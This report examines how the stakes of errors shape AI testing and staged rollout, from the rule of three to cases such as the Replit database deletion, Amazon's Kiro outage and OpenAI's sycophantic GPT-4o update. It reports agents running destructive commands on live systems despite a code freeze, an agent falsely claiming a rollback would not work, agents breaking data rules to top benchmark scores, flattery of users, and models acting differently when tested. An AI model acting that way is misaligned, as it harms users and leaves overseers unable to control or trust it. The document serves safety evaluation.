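# How the stakes of errors shape the evaluation and staged rollout of AI products

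## Stakes, testing and staged rollout: the basic ideas and arithmetic

The harm an AI product's mistakes can do varies widely from one use to another. A programmer can delete a wrong code suggestion with one keystroke, while a wrong turn by a driverless car can kill someone. Developers, hospitals and regulators consider this difference when deciding how to test a product and how much evidence to ask for before release. Many also use a staged rollout, releasing the product to more people, places or tasks in steps, with a check before each one.

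A single product can make both minor and dangerous mistakes, and a plain count of wrong answers would treat them as equal. Abrol, Chia and colleagues describe an AI helpline for pregnant women in *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*. One user writes that her mother-in-law is angry with her, and the AI replies that this does not appear to be medical and asks for a question about her health. The answer is clumsy (a human operator might have mentioned counselling), but she has lost a minute at most. Another user has had a headache and been vomiting since the previous morning, and cannot see properly. The AI begins its reply by saying that headaches can be common in early pregnancy, but it recognises the danger signs and connects her to a nurse. If it had stopped after those opening words, she might have stayed at home with a dangerous complication.

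The stakes of a use are how bad an error in it would be. Reversibility matters nearly as much as severity, because an error that can be corrected, such as a wrong charge, does less lasting harm than one that can't, such as a mistaken amputation. Exposure is the number of people, decisions or miles that a system's errors can reach in a given period. Speed of detection determines how long errors continue, which might be seconds for a broken web page and a year for a missed tumour. It also matters who bears the harm. An organisation that automates a helpline to save money does not bear the harm when the helpline misses an emergency, so its own losses are a poor guide to how much it should test.

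A product with a modest error rate can still make a great many errors if it is used often enough. For the New York Times, the start-up Oumi checked 4,326 Google searches and found that AI-written summaries from the newer of two models were correct 91% of the time. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, extrapolates to roughly 225 billion false summaries a year, given more than 5 trillion searches. Nine percent of 5 trillion is 450 billion, so the figure makes sense only if about half of all searches bring up a summary. The extrapolation is shaky because Oumi took its questions from a standard test set, not from what people type. Google also sees "serious holes" in the study, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. But even a tenth of Chandler's figure would be about 60 million wrong answers a day, most of them presumably harmless.

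The stakes of an error depend on how a model is used, not on the model itself. *Deploying AI*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the example of a diagnostic program. The stakes may be low if it only reminds doctors of possibilities they might have forgotten, and high if they rely on it. Similarly, guidance on medical software from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2025) treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their intended contexts of use differ. One of its examples is a program that relieves pain. Cancer patients who use it alongside painkillers still have the painkillers if the program fails. IMDRF suggests that the risk is higher for osteoarthritis patients who cannot take other pain relief, because the program is their only treatment.

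Reminding can be hard to separate from deciding. IMDRF also describes software that searches health records for signs of pre-diabetes and passes flagged patients to a clinician. The clinician reviews every flag but never sees the patients the software passed over, so the software in effect decides for them. IMDRF still rates the likely impact as fairly low, because routine care offers other chances to notice the symptoms. Stakes can also rise with no change in the code, if doctors who once treated a tool as a reminder come to rely on it.

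### What each step of testing can reveal

Offline evaluation tests a product before release, using stored cases, simulations or expert review, without affecting real users. For the pregnancy helpline, Abrol and colleagues would have experts or representative users write ideal answers to typical questions, then score the AI's answers for relevance, empathy and completeness. Developers can repeat the test after every change and include emergencies that are rare in live use. But they can't learn from it how the AI would answer questions they left out, or what a frightened person would do after reading an answer.

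In silent mode, also called shadow mode, a system runs on live data while nobody sees or acts on its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can reveal a fault before it affects patients. A team at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto had built a model to predict, from ultrasound images, which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery for an obstruction. Offline it reached an AUC of 0.90. (AUC measures how well a model ranks sick cases above healthy ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.) In silent mode, on 523 new observations, the AUC was 0.50, and the model labelled every kidney as obstructed. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Re-saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.85. Adjusting for age and side barely helped, though the team had suspected that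 the new patients were younger and more often had the obstruction on the right. A retrained version reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

Silent mode excludes clinicians' reactions by design, so it cannot show whether they will ignore a correct warning or follow a wrong one. Many teams running silent trials also check less than Kwong's did. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical accuracy measures, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was wrong with the patients. Chatbots are harder to test silently because a user's second message depends on the first reply. Evaluators can judge a silent chatbot's single replies to someone else's conversation, but they can hardly test how it would handle a whole conversation itself.

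In an A/B test, experimenters give a random group of live users the new version of a product and compare their outcomes with those of the other group. Because the groups are random, the experimenters can attribute a difference to the new version. But they learn only about the outcomes they measure, and the easiest to measure are clicks, return visits and ratings. Abrol and colleagues warn that engagement can mislead, since a student may use an AI tutor a great deal and learn less. To find out whether a product does any good, they recommend randomised trials that measure the outcome that matters. The Brazilian state of Espírito Santo ran such a trial of Letrus, a platform that gives pupils feedback on their essays, and expanded it statewide after its users scored higher on national writing tests than other pupils.

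A small first release is only meant to show whether anything breaks. Software engineers call this canarying, after the canaries miners used to detect gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes exposing a small share of live traffic to a change for a limited time and comparing the results with those from the rest of the traffic. A gate is the condition the new version must meet before the rollout continues, and a rollback is the withdrawal of that version and a return to the earlier state. Google recommends crude measures, such as crashes and failed requests, for the earliest and smallest stage, and subtler ones as the stages grow. A small release cannot reveal faults that are too rare or too slow to appear in that share of traffic in that time.

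Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and reviewing errors, complaints and outcomes after release, and continues after the product has reached everyone. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain why earlier tests cannot replace it. Generative models can produce different outputs from the same input, controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests. Monitoring at full scale offers the best chance of catching very rare failures, but only after they have reached real people. Rao and colleagues also found that monitoring methods are immature and that companies share too little information about incidents.

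Medical researchers tend to arrange these steps in a long sequence. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes six steps for software that would help choose heart-rhythm drugs: tests on past patients, tests on patients from other places and periods, silent mode, an early study with clinicians, a randomised trial, and surveillance after release. Simple arithmetic shows why nobody would put a song recommender through all six.

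### Expected harm

The expected harm from a product over a given period is

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{error rate} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{severity}$$

Suppose two products each make one error in 1,000 uses (all figures here are invented). One completes lines of code ten million times a day, and each wrong completion wastes two seconds of a programmer's time, worth about 5 cents. Its 10,000 errors a day do 500 dollars of harm. The other sets 2,000 drug doses a day, and nurses give the doses as set. One wrong dose in ten injures the patient, at a cost of 50,000 dollars, so the average wrong dose costs 5,000 dollars. With two errors a day, the dosing tool does 10,000 dollars of harm on average, which is 20 times the harm of the code tool with one five-thousandth of the uses. To reduce that harm to 500 dollars a day, its makers would have to cut its error rate to 1 in 20,000.

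The formula assigns every error the same average harm, so a careful user does the calculation separately for each kind of error and adds the results. Kwong and colleagues made an informal version of this calculation when they set their model's cut-off to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, accepting more false alarms because missed obstructions would do particular damage. The formula also measures lost time and injury in the same unit, which many people would reject, and it doesn't account for who bears the harm.

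The error rate may also be unknown. IMDRF uses the usual definition of risk, the probability of harm combined with its severity, but notes that there is no broad agreement on how to estimate the probability that software fails. It suggests setting that probability to 1, which means assuming that the software will fail and estimating the risk from what would have to happen next for someone to be harmed.

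### How many clean trials are enough?

How could the makers of the dosing tool show an error rate as low as 1 in 20,000? A run without failures does not prove that the rate is zero. What they can work out is how high the true failure rate *p* could be before a clean run of *n* trials became implausible. One trial goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent trials all go well with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Set that probability to 5% and take logarithms:

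$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, which leaves

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. After *n* trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that surgeons remember it, for *n* above 30, when the literature reports a complication rate of zero. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, and below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The dosing tool's target takes 60,000, which is a month of silent mode at 2,000 doses a day. The code tool gets through 3,000 cases in 26 seconds. High-stakes products often need the most evidence and gather it slowly.

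The test is also hard to pass. A tool with a true failure rate of 1 in 30,000, three times better than a requirement of 1 in 10,000, has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. After one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the testers need about 47,000 trials to show that the tool meets the requirement. The 3/*n* bound is a deliberately pessimistic limit, not a best guess at the failure rate, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several such limits.

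The derivation assumes that the trials resemble real use, that failures are independent, and that *p* stays constant. Each assumption is doubtful in AI testing. For example, 30,000 answers to exam-style questions without an error put an upper bound on the failure rate for such questions, but provide little evidence about the failure rate in other uses.

Dependence between trials is easier to overlook. The Toronto model's failure in silent mode was one fault repeated across hundreds of images, and its makers could have tested any number of JPEG files without finding it. Those 523 observations also came from only 150 patients, so they carry less information than 523 independent ones. If cases come in clusters of ten that succeed or fail together, 30,000 trials carry about as much information as 3,000 independent ones, and the bound is 1 in 1,000.

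A run without failures is evidence only about the version that produced it. Abrol and colleagues point out that suppliers constantly refine most commercial models, so an organisation that builds on one may have excellent evidence about a model no longer in use. Strictly, the count of failure-free trials restarts at zero with each new version. Developers can argue that most of the old evidence still applies after a small change, but the rule of three doesn't support that judgement.

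Even a valid bound on the failure rate can allow many failures at scale. With a million uses a day, a rate just under 1 in 10,000 allows nearly 100 failures a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that developers typically test on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions daily. A model that refuses a dangerous request almost every time may still comply once in many attempts, so they estimate the probability of a bad output for each test query, which counting clean trials can't do. They then extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries to the riskiest ones that a larger deployment would meet. Using 900 queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances, they forecast the risk at 90,000 queries and came within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of cases. That is a wide margin where a single failure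 can be catastrophic, and the method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones.

### How a stage limits harm

When testing cannot rule out a fault, developers can limit how many people encounter it. The number who encounter a faulty version is the number exposed per day times the days until developers detect the fault and roll the version back. In Google's example, a new version fails 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail. Suppose instead that a product has a million users a day, a fault hurts 1 in 1,000 of them, and staff find and remove it after three days. A full release would hurt 3,000 people, and a release to 1% of users would hurt 30.

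Google assumes for this comparison that detection takes about as long in both cases, which favors small stages. If staff notice the fault only after 30 complaints, the full release produces those within an hour and the 1% stage in three days, and 30 people are harmed either way. The small stage then reduces only the harm done afterwards, while staff confirm the problem and withdraw the version. If that takes three more days, another 3,000 people are harmed in the full release and another 30 in the 1% stage. Small stages also make faults harder to see. Google notes that an overall error rate of 1% may be indistinguishable from ordinary errors unless engineers track the new version separately.

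The rule of three also limits what a rollout stage can rule out. If 10,000 people a day each use the product once, a three-day stage supplies 30,000 trials. If no faults appear, the stage can exclude only faults more common than about 1 in 10,000 uses. A gate with a lower limit needs a larger or longer stage, which exposes more people to any fault.

These methods work when each error does little harm and a rollback fixes the problem. They fail when a single error can kill someone, because a rollback can't undo a death. Google's model covers only the availability of a service, and a footnote excludes incidents such as data leaks. A leak through 1% of the traffic can be as bad as a leak through all of it, because copies spread, and harm is then no longer proportional to exposure. A stage can also be too short to reveal slow harm. If a missed tumour takes a year to become apparent, a month without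 incidents proves very little, and the rollout can reach everyone before the first sign of trouble. Expected harm can mislead too. A one-in-a-million chance of a 10-billion-dollar disaster has the same expected harm as a certain loss of 10,000 dollars, but a company can survive and learn from only the smaller loss. In uses with these risks, most of the evidence has to come before exposure, from offline evaluation and silent mode, or a competent person has to check each output before it takes effect.

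### Risk-based testing and safety cases

Risk-based testing means choosing what to test, and how thoroughly, according to how much harm a failure could do. Testers list how a product can go wrong, rate each failure by likelihood and severity (IMDRF's example of a severity scale runs from negligible to catastrophic), and put most of their effort into the worst. The makers of the pregnancy helpline would put little effort into testing answers about mothers-in-law and a great deal into testing answers about blurred vision. IMDRF wants developers to categorise the risk before they add safeguards, rather than by the residual risk that remains once all the safeguards are in place. Otherwise developers could use an untested safeguard to justify lighter testing. Some laws sort uses into risk classes, which settles part of this judgement in advance.

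A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For the imaginary dosing tool, the objective might be fewer than one wrong dose in 20,000, and the evidence 60,000 clean doses in silent mode. The argument would have to explain why those doses resemble next year's, and the scope would name the wards and the drugs. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the British nuclear industry began using the method formally in 1965 and that it has since spread to fields such as car-making and healthcare. They complain that AI developers use the name without following enough of the practice. Aerospace engineers argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design,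 whereas many safety cases for advanced AI rely mainly on tests around release having found nothing wrong. Critics use the term "paper safety" for a safety case written only to confirm a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start the safety case when they start building the system and keep revising it until the system is retired.

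## Code assistants: from suggestions to agents that act on live systems

Code assistants began as tools that suggested how to finish a line of code, and some are now agents that run commands on a company's live systems. The models improved, but the stakes rose mostly because people gave the newer tools more permissions.

### Completing a line of code

GitHub Copilot suggests the next few words or lines as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts, edits or ignores the suggestion. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes how the company tested a new model for this feature. The offline tests insert the model's suggestions into real projects, then build each project and run its unit tests to see whether the code still works. In one failure, the model completed a variable name as "dataet" instead of "dataset". Code that runs can still be clumsy or irrelevant, so a second language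 model grades the suggestions for quality, relevance and helpfulness.

Developers at the company and its partners then try the model in their own work, and specialists in particular programming languages judge its style. Finally, GitHub runs an A/B test on ordinary users, measuring how often they accept a suggestion, how long they wait for it, and how many of the accepted characters stay in the code. It releases a model only if the improvements are statistically significant. The new model raised the number of retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%, and it cut the delay by 35%. In a post on a related feature, GitHub reports training dozens of candidate models a month and putting every one through the same three stages.

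GitHub's main difficulty was choosing what to measure. It had built the original Copilot to maximise the acceptance rate, and later realised that this could favour short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept but save little work. Training for an early version of the new model favoured longer completions instead, and the model padded them with unnecessary comments until GitHub added a penalty.

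This is light testing compared with a silent trial in a hospital, but it seems about right for this use. A person sees each suggestion before it has any effect, and a bad one wastes a few seconds. After that, the code usually has to compile, pass automated tests and get through a colleague's review. These checks are weakest against errors that look correct. If the programmer doesn't notice a security hole in a suggestion, the characters stay in the file and count as a success in GitHub's metric.

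The protection also depends on people continuing to read the code. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an Amazon engineer says people rely on AI so heavily that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". Nolan also cites a CodeRabbit analysis of 470 proposed code changes, in which the AI-written ones had about 1.7 times as many issues as the human-written ones. CodeRabbit sells code review, so it has an interest in the result.

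### The Replit deletion

An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it run commands, read the results and choose the next command. These commands can run without a person approving them first, so a mistake can take effect immediately.

Replit sells a platform on which people build software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had been building an app on it for nine days. He had declared a code freeze, which bars changes to the live system, and according to SaaStr's published account, he had repeated the instruction in eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent nevertheless responded to some empty database query results by running destructive commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

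The agent could do so because Replit apps then had a single database for development and live data. Lemkin had assumed there were two. The warnings may have made the agent less likely to run a destructive command, but it still had permission to run one.

Lemkin recovered the records by hand after the agent told him that a rollback would not work (Fortune, 2025). SaaStr calls the agent's statement deception, but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so a confident wrong guess would explain the statement equally well. The agent's much-quoted remark that it had "panicked" is also weak evidence, since a model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything. The false statement nearly made a recoverable loss permanent, because someone who believes there is no backup has no reason to try restoring the data.

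Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". Within days the company began separating development databases from live ones. It also improved its restore function and announced a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making any. SaaStr welcomed these measures but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

The current rules are stricter. According to Replit's documentation, the agent can edit the development database but not the live one, which it normally reads through a read-only copy. Changes to the structure of the development database, such as a deleted column, still reach the live database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags the changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a copy of the live system, and applies them only after the user approves. But if the agent has renamed a column and the user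 fails to confirm the rename when asked, the column's data is lost. Users who delete a whole database by mistake have seven days to ask for it back.

Under Replit's previous system, a copied app could keep using the original app's database. The company did not shut down the last of these shared databases until June 2026, eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

### Amazon's outage and the argument over its cause

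In December 2025 a similar failure happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which has far more experience of running live systems. GeekWire summarises a Financial Times report, based on four people familiar with the matter, that AWS had a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment".

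Amazon published a rebuttal, saying that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. The company blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

Despite the tone of their exchange, the Financial Times and Amazon both describe an agent with too much access. The newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, reported that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, as they normally would. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".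 Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the environment, though it's less clear that a person would have chosen that repair. The remedy is the same either way, and Amazon adopted it by making peer review mandatory for access to production (its live systems).

It is harder to establish what Amazon changed after a second round of trouble. In March 2026 its retail site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which stopped customers from checking out for about six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes an internal note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" in changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Fortune (2026) reported that Treadwell also planned to make more senior engineers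 sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a temporary return to more human checks, and the news aggregator Particle.news mentions two-person reviews and audits across roughly 335 critical systems. If that is accurate, Amazon based the level of review on how critical a system was, whether a person or an AI wrote the change. That would fit both the reports of stricter review and the company's denial of special rules for AI.

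Amazon says that only one of the March incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving the tool, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer made the change, so limiting the tool's permissions would not have prevented the incident.

### Making mistakes cheap

Engineers had safeguards against this kind of accident long before AI agents, because people also delete databases by mistake. Separate test and live environments let an agent experiment where no customer's data is at risk. Limited permissions protect the live system, for example by allowing an account to read records but not delete them. Backups let engineers restore lost data after a delay, as long as the agent can't delete the backups too. Requiring human approval can stop an irreversible command before it runs.

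Gradual release helps with faults in the code an agent has written. It might also have helped Amazon in March, when, the company said, its systems let one user error have "broader impact than it should have". It doesn't help when a deletion removes every customer's records at once.

Nolan reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. Because of a set-up mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not distinguish real systems from those that were safe to delete. The agent erased the live site, including a database with years of course data, and Grigorev needed help from AWS support to restore it. He later wrote that by letting the agent make and execute the changes from start to finish, he had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

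A working backup can greatly reduce the losses from an agent's errors. Suppose that one in every 10,000 commands an agent runs is destructive, and that 5,000 developers at a company each let it run 200 commands a day (the figures are again invented). The agent then runs 100 destructive commands a day. If a developer whose time costs 90 dollars an hour can use a backup to undo each one in ten minutes, the company loses 1,500 dollars a day, or 30 cents per developer. Few companies would give up a useful tool over that. If there is no backup and each command destroys work worth 20,000 dollars, the company loses 2 million dollars a day.

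The agent's makers would have to cut the rate of destructive commands to about 1 in 13 million to bring that loss back down to 1,500 dollars through accuracy alone. By the rule of three, showing that they had succeeded would take around 40 million clean commands, which is 40 days of work by all 5,000 developers. Reliable backups achieve the same reduction without any improvement in the model. But if restoring works only 99 times out of 100, the daily loss is about 21,500 dollars, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the one restore that fails. A company that relies on backups to justify giving its agents more freedom should therefore test its restore process as carefully as it tests the agents.

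If developers had to approve every command an agent ran, each would see a destructive one about once in 50 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. By then, hardly anyone would still be reading the commands. If the agent instead asked only before the 1% of commands that nobody can undo, and all the destructive mistakes were in that group, each developer would get two requests a day. One request in 100 would be a mistake, which is common enough to keep people alert. Claude Code lets users choose which actions need their permission. Nolan notes that some users prefer to let the agent decide more for itself, partly to save time.

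### Success on every try

An agent that handles a task correctly today may fail at the same task tomorrow, with the same instructions. Researchers measure this with repeated runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) uses two measures, pass@k and pass^k. The first is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, and the second is the chance that all of them do. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

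$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{pass}^{k} = p^k$$

An agent with a 90% success rate has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but only a 73% chance of succeeding all three times.

The right metric for a code assistant depends on whether its mistakes can be undone. A developer who can discard a bad attempt and ask again can use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An agent working directly on a live database may not get a second attempt, so its owner should look at pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. Developers who quote pass@k for an agent with live access are in effect assuming that its failures do no harm.

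The gap between the two is large in practice. *ORAgentBench* (2026) reports three identical runs of an agent built on the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on planning and optimisation problems from operations research:

| Difficulty | Average single try | At least one success in three | Success in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 39.6% | 56.3% | 21.9% |
| Medium | 28.5% | 43.9% | 14.6% |
| Hard | 13.7% | 32.4% | 2.9% |

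If the attempts were independent and every easy task were equally hard, the agent would have solved only about 6% of the easy tasks three times in a row. It did better because it solves some of them nearly every time. A company deciding on permissions could therefore let the agent act alone on the tasks it handles consistently and keep a person in charge of the others.

Stronger models have the same problem. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 284 tasks that involved answering questions about a body of code, writing tests or reorganising code without changing what it does. GPT-5.4 averaged 43.5% on a single try but solved only 29.2% of the tasks on all three tries. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 41.9% and also solved 29.2% on all three.

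Newer models may be more consistent between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of agents that build and update web applications, ran each closed model three times, and Claude Fable 5's overall grade hardly changed. But results on individual tasks can change while the average stays steady, because new failures and new successes cancel out. In *WatchPoint* (2026), another web-development test, 113 of 980 tasks switched between pass and fail across two runs that should have been identical. The average is therefore little help to a company that needs to know how an agent will handle its own task when its database is at risk.

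*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of the question. The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service, running each task five times. They scored consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and averaged the scores across tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Consistency was low in every model, and overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years while accuracy rose much more. Many models handled simulated technical faults well but did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.

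The customer-service test had only 26 usable tasks, and neither test involved running commands on live servers, so the scores don't carry over directly to coding agents. The treatment of severity carries over better. Recent models broke the customer-service test's rules less often, and serious violations were rare, but Rabanser and colleagues still report safety separately from the overall score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look fine on average.

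In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. Results typically varied more across identical runs of one combination than across the averages of the six combinations, so a company choosing between two agents after a few trials could easily pick the worse one.

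In 10 of the 312 runs, the agent's code broke the rules on data, for example by training on the evaluation file, and those runs included the seven highest scores. A team that ran the agent several times and kept the best result would therefore tend to keep a run that broke the rules. Excluding those runs first and then taking the best of three gave reliably better results than a single run. This works because a failed attempt at a prediction program does no harm, but it would not work for deletions on a live system, where each attempt takes effect.

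### Widening an agent's permissions

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from an isolated pilot to live work, and require more reliability as agents gain autonomy. They point out that if nobody can predict which tasks an agent will get wrong, a 90% success rate can be good enough for an assistant but too low for unsupervised work. After the deletion of its data, SaaStr similarly concluded that agents should start with minimal permissions and be given more as they prove reliable.

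Most of the rules that companies have published limit damage in sensible ways, but they don't grant an agent access based on whether it has reached a stated level of reliability. For example, Replit sets its agent's permissions by environment, with free editing in development and read-only access to live data. Claude Code leaves much of the choice of permissions to the user. Amazon added a review by a second person.

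A company that wanted such a rule could take much of the evidence from its own approval requests. In the invented example, 5,000 developers answer 10,000 requests a day, and each answer records whether a competent person thought the command was safe. As in silent mode, the company can measure how often the agent would have made a mistake without running the harmful commands. With one mistake in 100 requests, this agent would be far from ready to delete anything unsupervised. If a later version handled 30,000 requests without a mistake, which would take three days, the rule of three would put its error rate below 1 in 10,000 for requests of that kind. However, developers who approve everything without reading would produce the same record, so the company would have to include some commands it knows to be harmful, in a test environment, and check whether anyone refuses them.

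## The ChatGPT update that was rolled back in April 2025

A chatbot's reply, like a suggested line of code, does nothing until someone acts on it. Readers are supposed to catch bad replies, which is harder when the replies flatter them. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that praised users and agreed with them so readily that the company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

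This fault is called sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the update, describes the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

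Telling someone that their mediocre poem is brilliant does very little harm, but a person who is congratulated for stopping their medication may end up in hospital.

### How the training tipped towards flattery

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. For each one, it trained the model on ideal replies written by people or other models, then applied reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models (the Model Spec), and whether users like it.

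The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A toy calculation shows how changes that pass separately can fail together. Suppose that training scores each reply for quality and for user approval, with a weight *w* on approval:

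$$\text{score} = (1-w) \times \text{quality} + w \times \text{approval}$$

In a simplified example, an honest criticism of someone's business plan gets 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9. The total score gives approval a weight of *w* and quality the remaining 1 − *w*. When *w* is 0.3, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.69. A change that raises *w* to 0.4 leaves it just ahead, at 0.74 to 0.72, so testing that change alone would reveal no problem. A second change of the same size raises *w* to 0.5, and the flattering reply then scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.70. OpenAI's real changes were more varied, but the company does describe a shift in the balance between signals.

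OpenAI's two accounts leave it slightly unclear how new its use of the thumbs data was. In the first, OpenAI describes such feedback as a routine part of shaping its models, while in the second it calls the signal an addition. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, accepted the second account. In his blog post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, named after OpenAI's, he was surprised that the company had apparently not used the data this way before, after collecting it for a couple of years.

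### Why every check passed

OpenAI's offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. However, none of the tests it required before deployment tracked sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while and the Model Spec explicitly discourages the behaviour. Researchers at the company were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work had not yet become part of the launch process. A simple test for sycophancy would be to submit the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a rival's, and see whether the verdict changes.

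The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. They also included questions about suicide and health. However, someone who wants reassurance about a bad decision is not malicious and may never mention either subject. OpenAI tested for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception too, but used the results more to track overall progress than to stop releases. Its checks for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, do not test whether the model reassures users about bad decisions.

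Expert testers came closest to catching the fault. Experienced staff at OpenAI talk to each new model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style, but some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

The last check was an A/B test on a small number of users. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies people preferred, and how they used the product, and the users seemed to like the new model. This was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had also trained the model on thumbs data, so it was likely to get better ratings. The test also could not show whether the replies users liked were good for them. GitHub had a milder form of the same problem with Copilot's acceptance rate.

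OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and a few testers' unease. It launched the update, and a week later said that this had been the wrong decision. Willison thought the biggest mistake was to let the automated evaluations and A/B tests outweigh the vibe checks. That seems right, although "slightly off" is a vague complaint, and a company that stopped every release over such a complaint would release very little. A more workable rule would have been to hold the update until someone had found out what the testers were noticing. Another week with the old version would have done users almost no harm, and the new one was about to reach hundreds of millions of people.

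### What an approval score leaves out

OpenAI did not give the size of its test group. Suppose it was 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time, or 5 million people, and that the update harmed 0.05% of the people who used it (an invented rate). The update would then harm 2,500 people in the test and 250,000 if everyone used it.

An average approval score would not reveal the 2,500 harmed users. If approval rose from 80% to 82% with the update, and all of them disliked every reply, they would lower the new average by about 0.04 of a percentage point. They might not even dislike the replies. A man whose chatbot agrees that his family is plotting against him may well press thumbs-up, and the harmful reply would then raise the update's score.

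The test group in this example is easily large enough to reveal the harm, if anyone counts it. Imagine that a program searches the conversations for signs of serious distress, and finds them in 0.15% of users on the old version. That is 7,500 people in a comparison group of 5 million. If the update adds 0.05 percentage points, the test group has 10,000. Chance alone would typically make the two counts differ by about

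$$\sqrt{7{,}500 + 10{,}000} \approx 130$$

so a gap of 2,500 would be unmistakable. With only 50,000 people in each group, the counts would be 75 and 100 and the typical chance difference 13, and a busy team might shrug that off.

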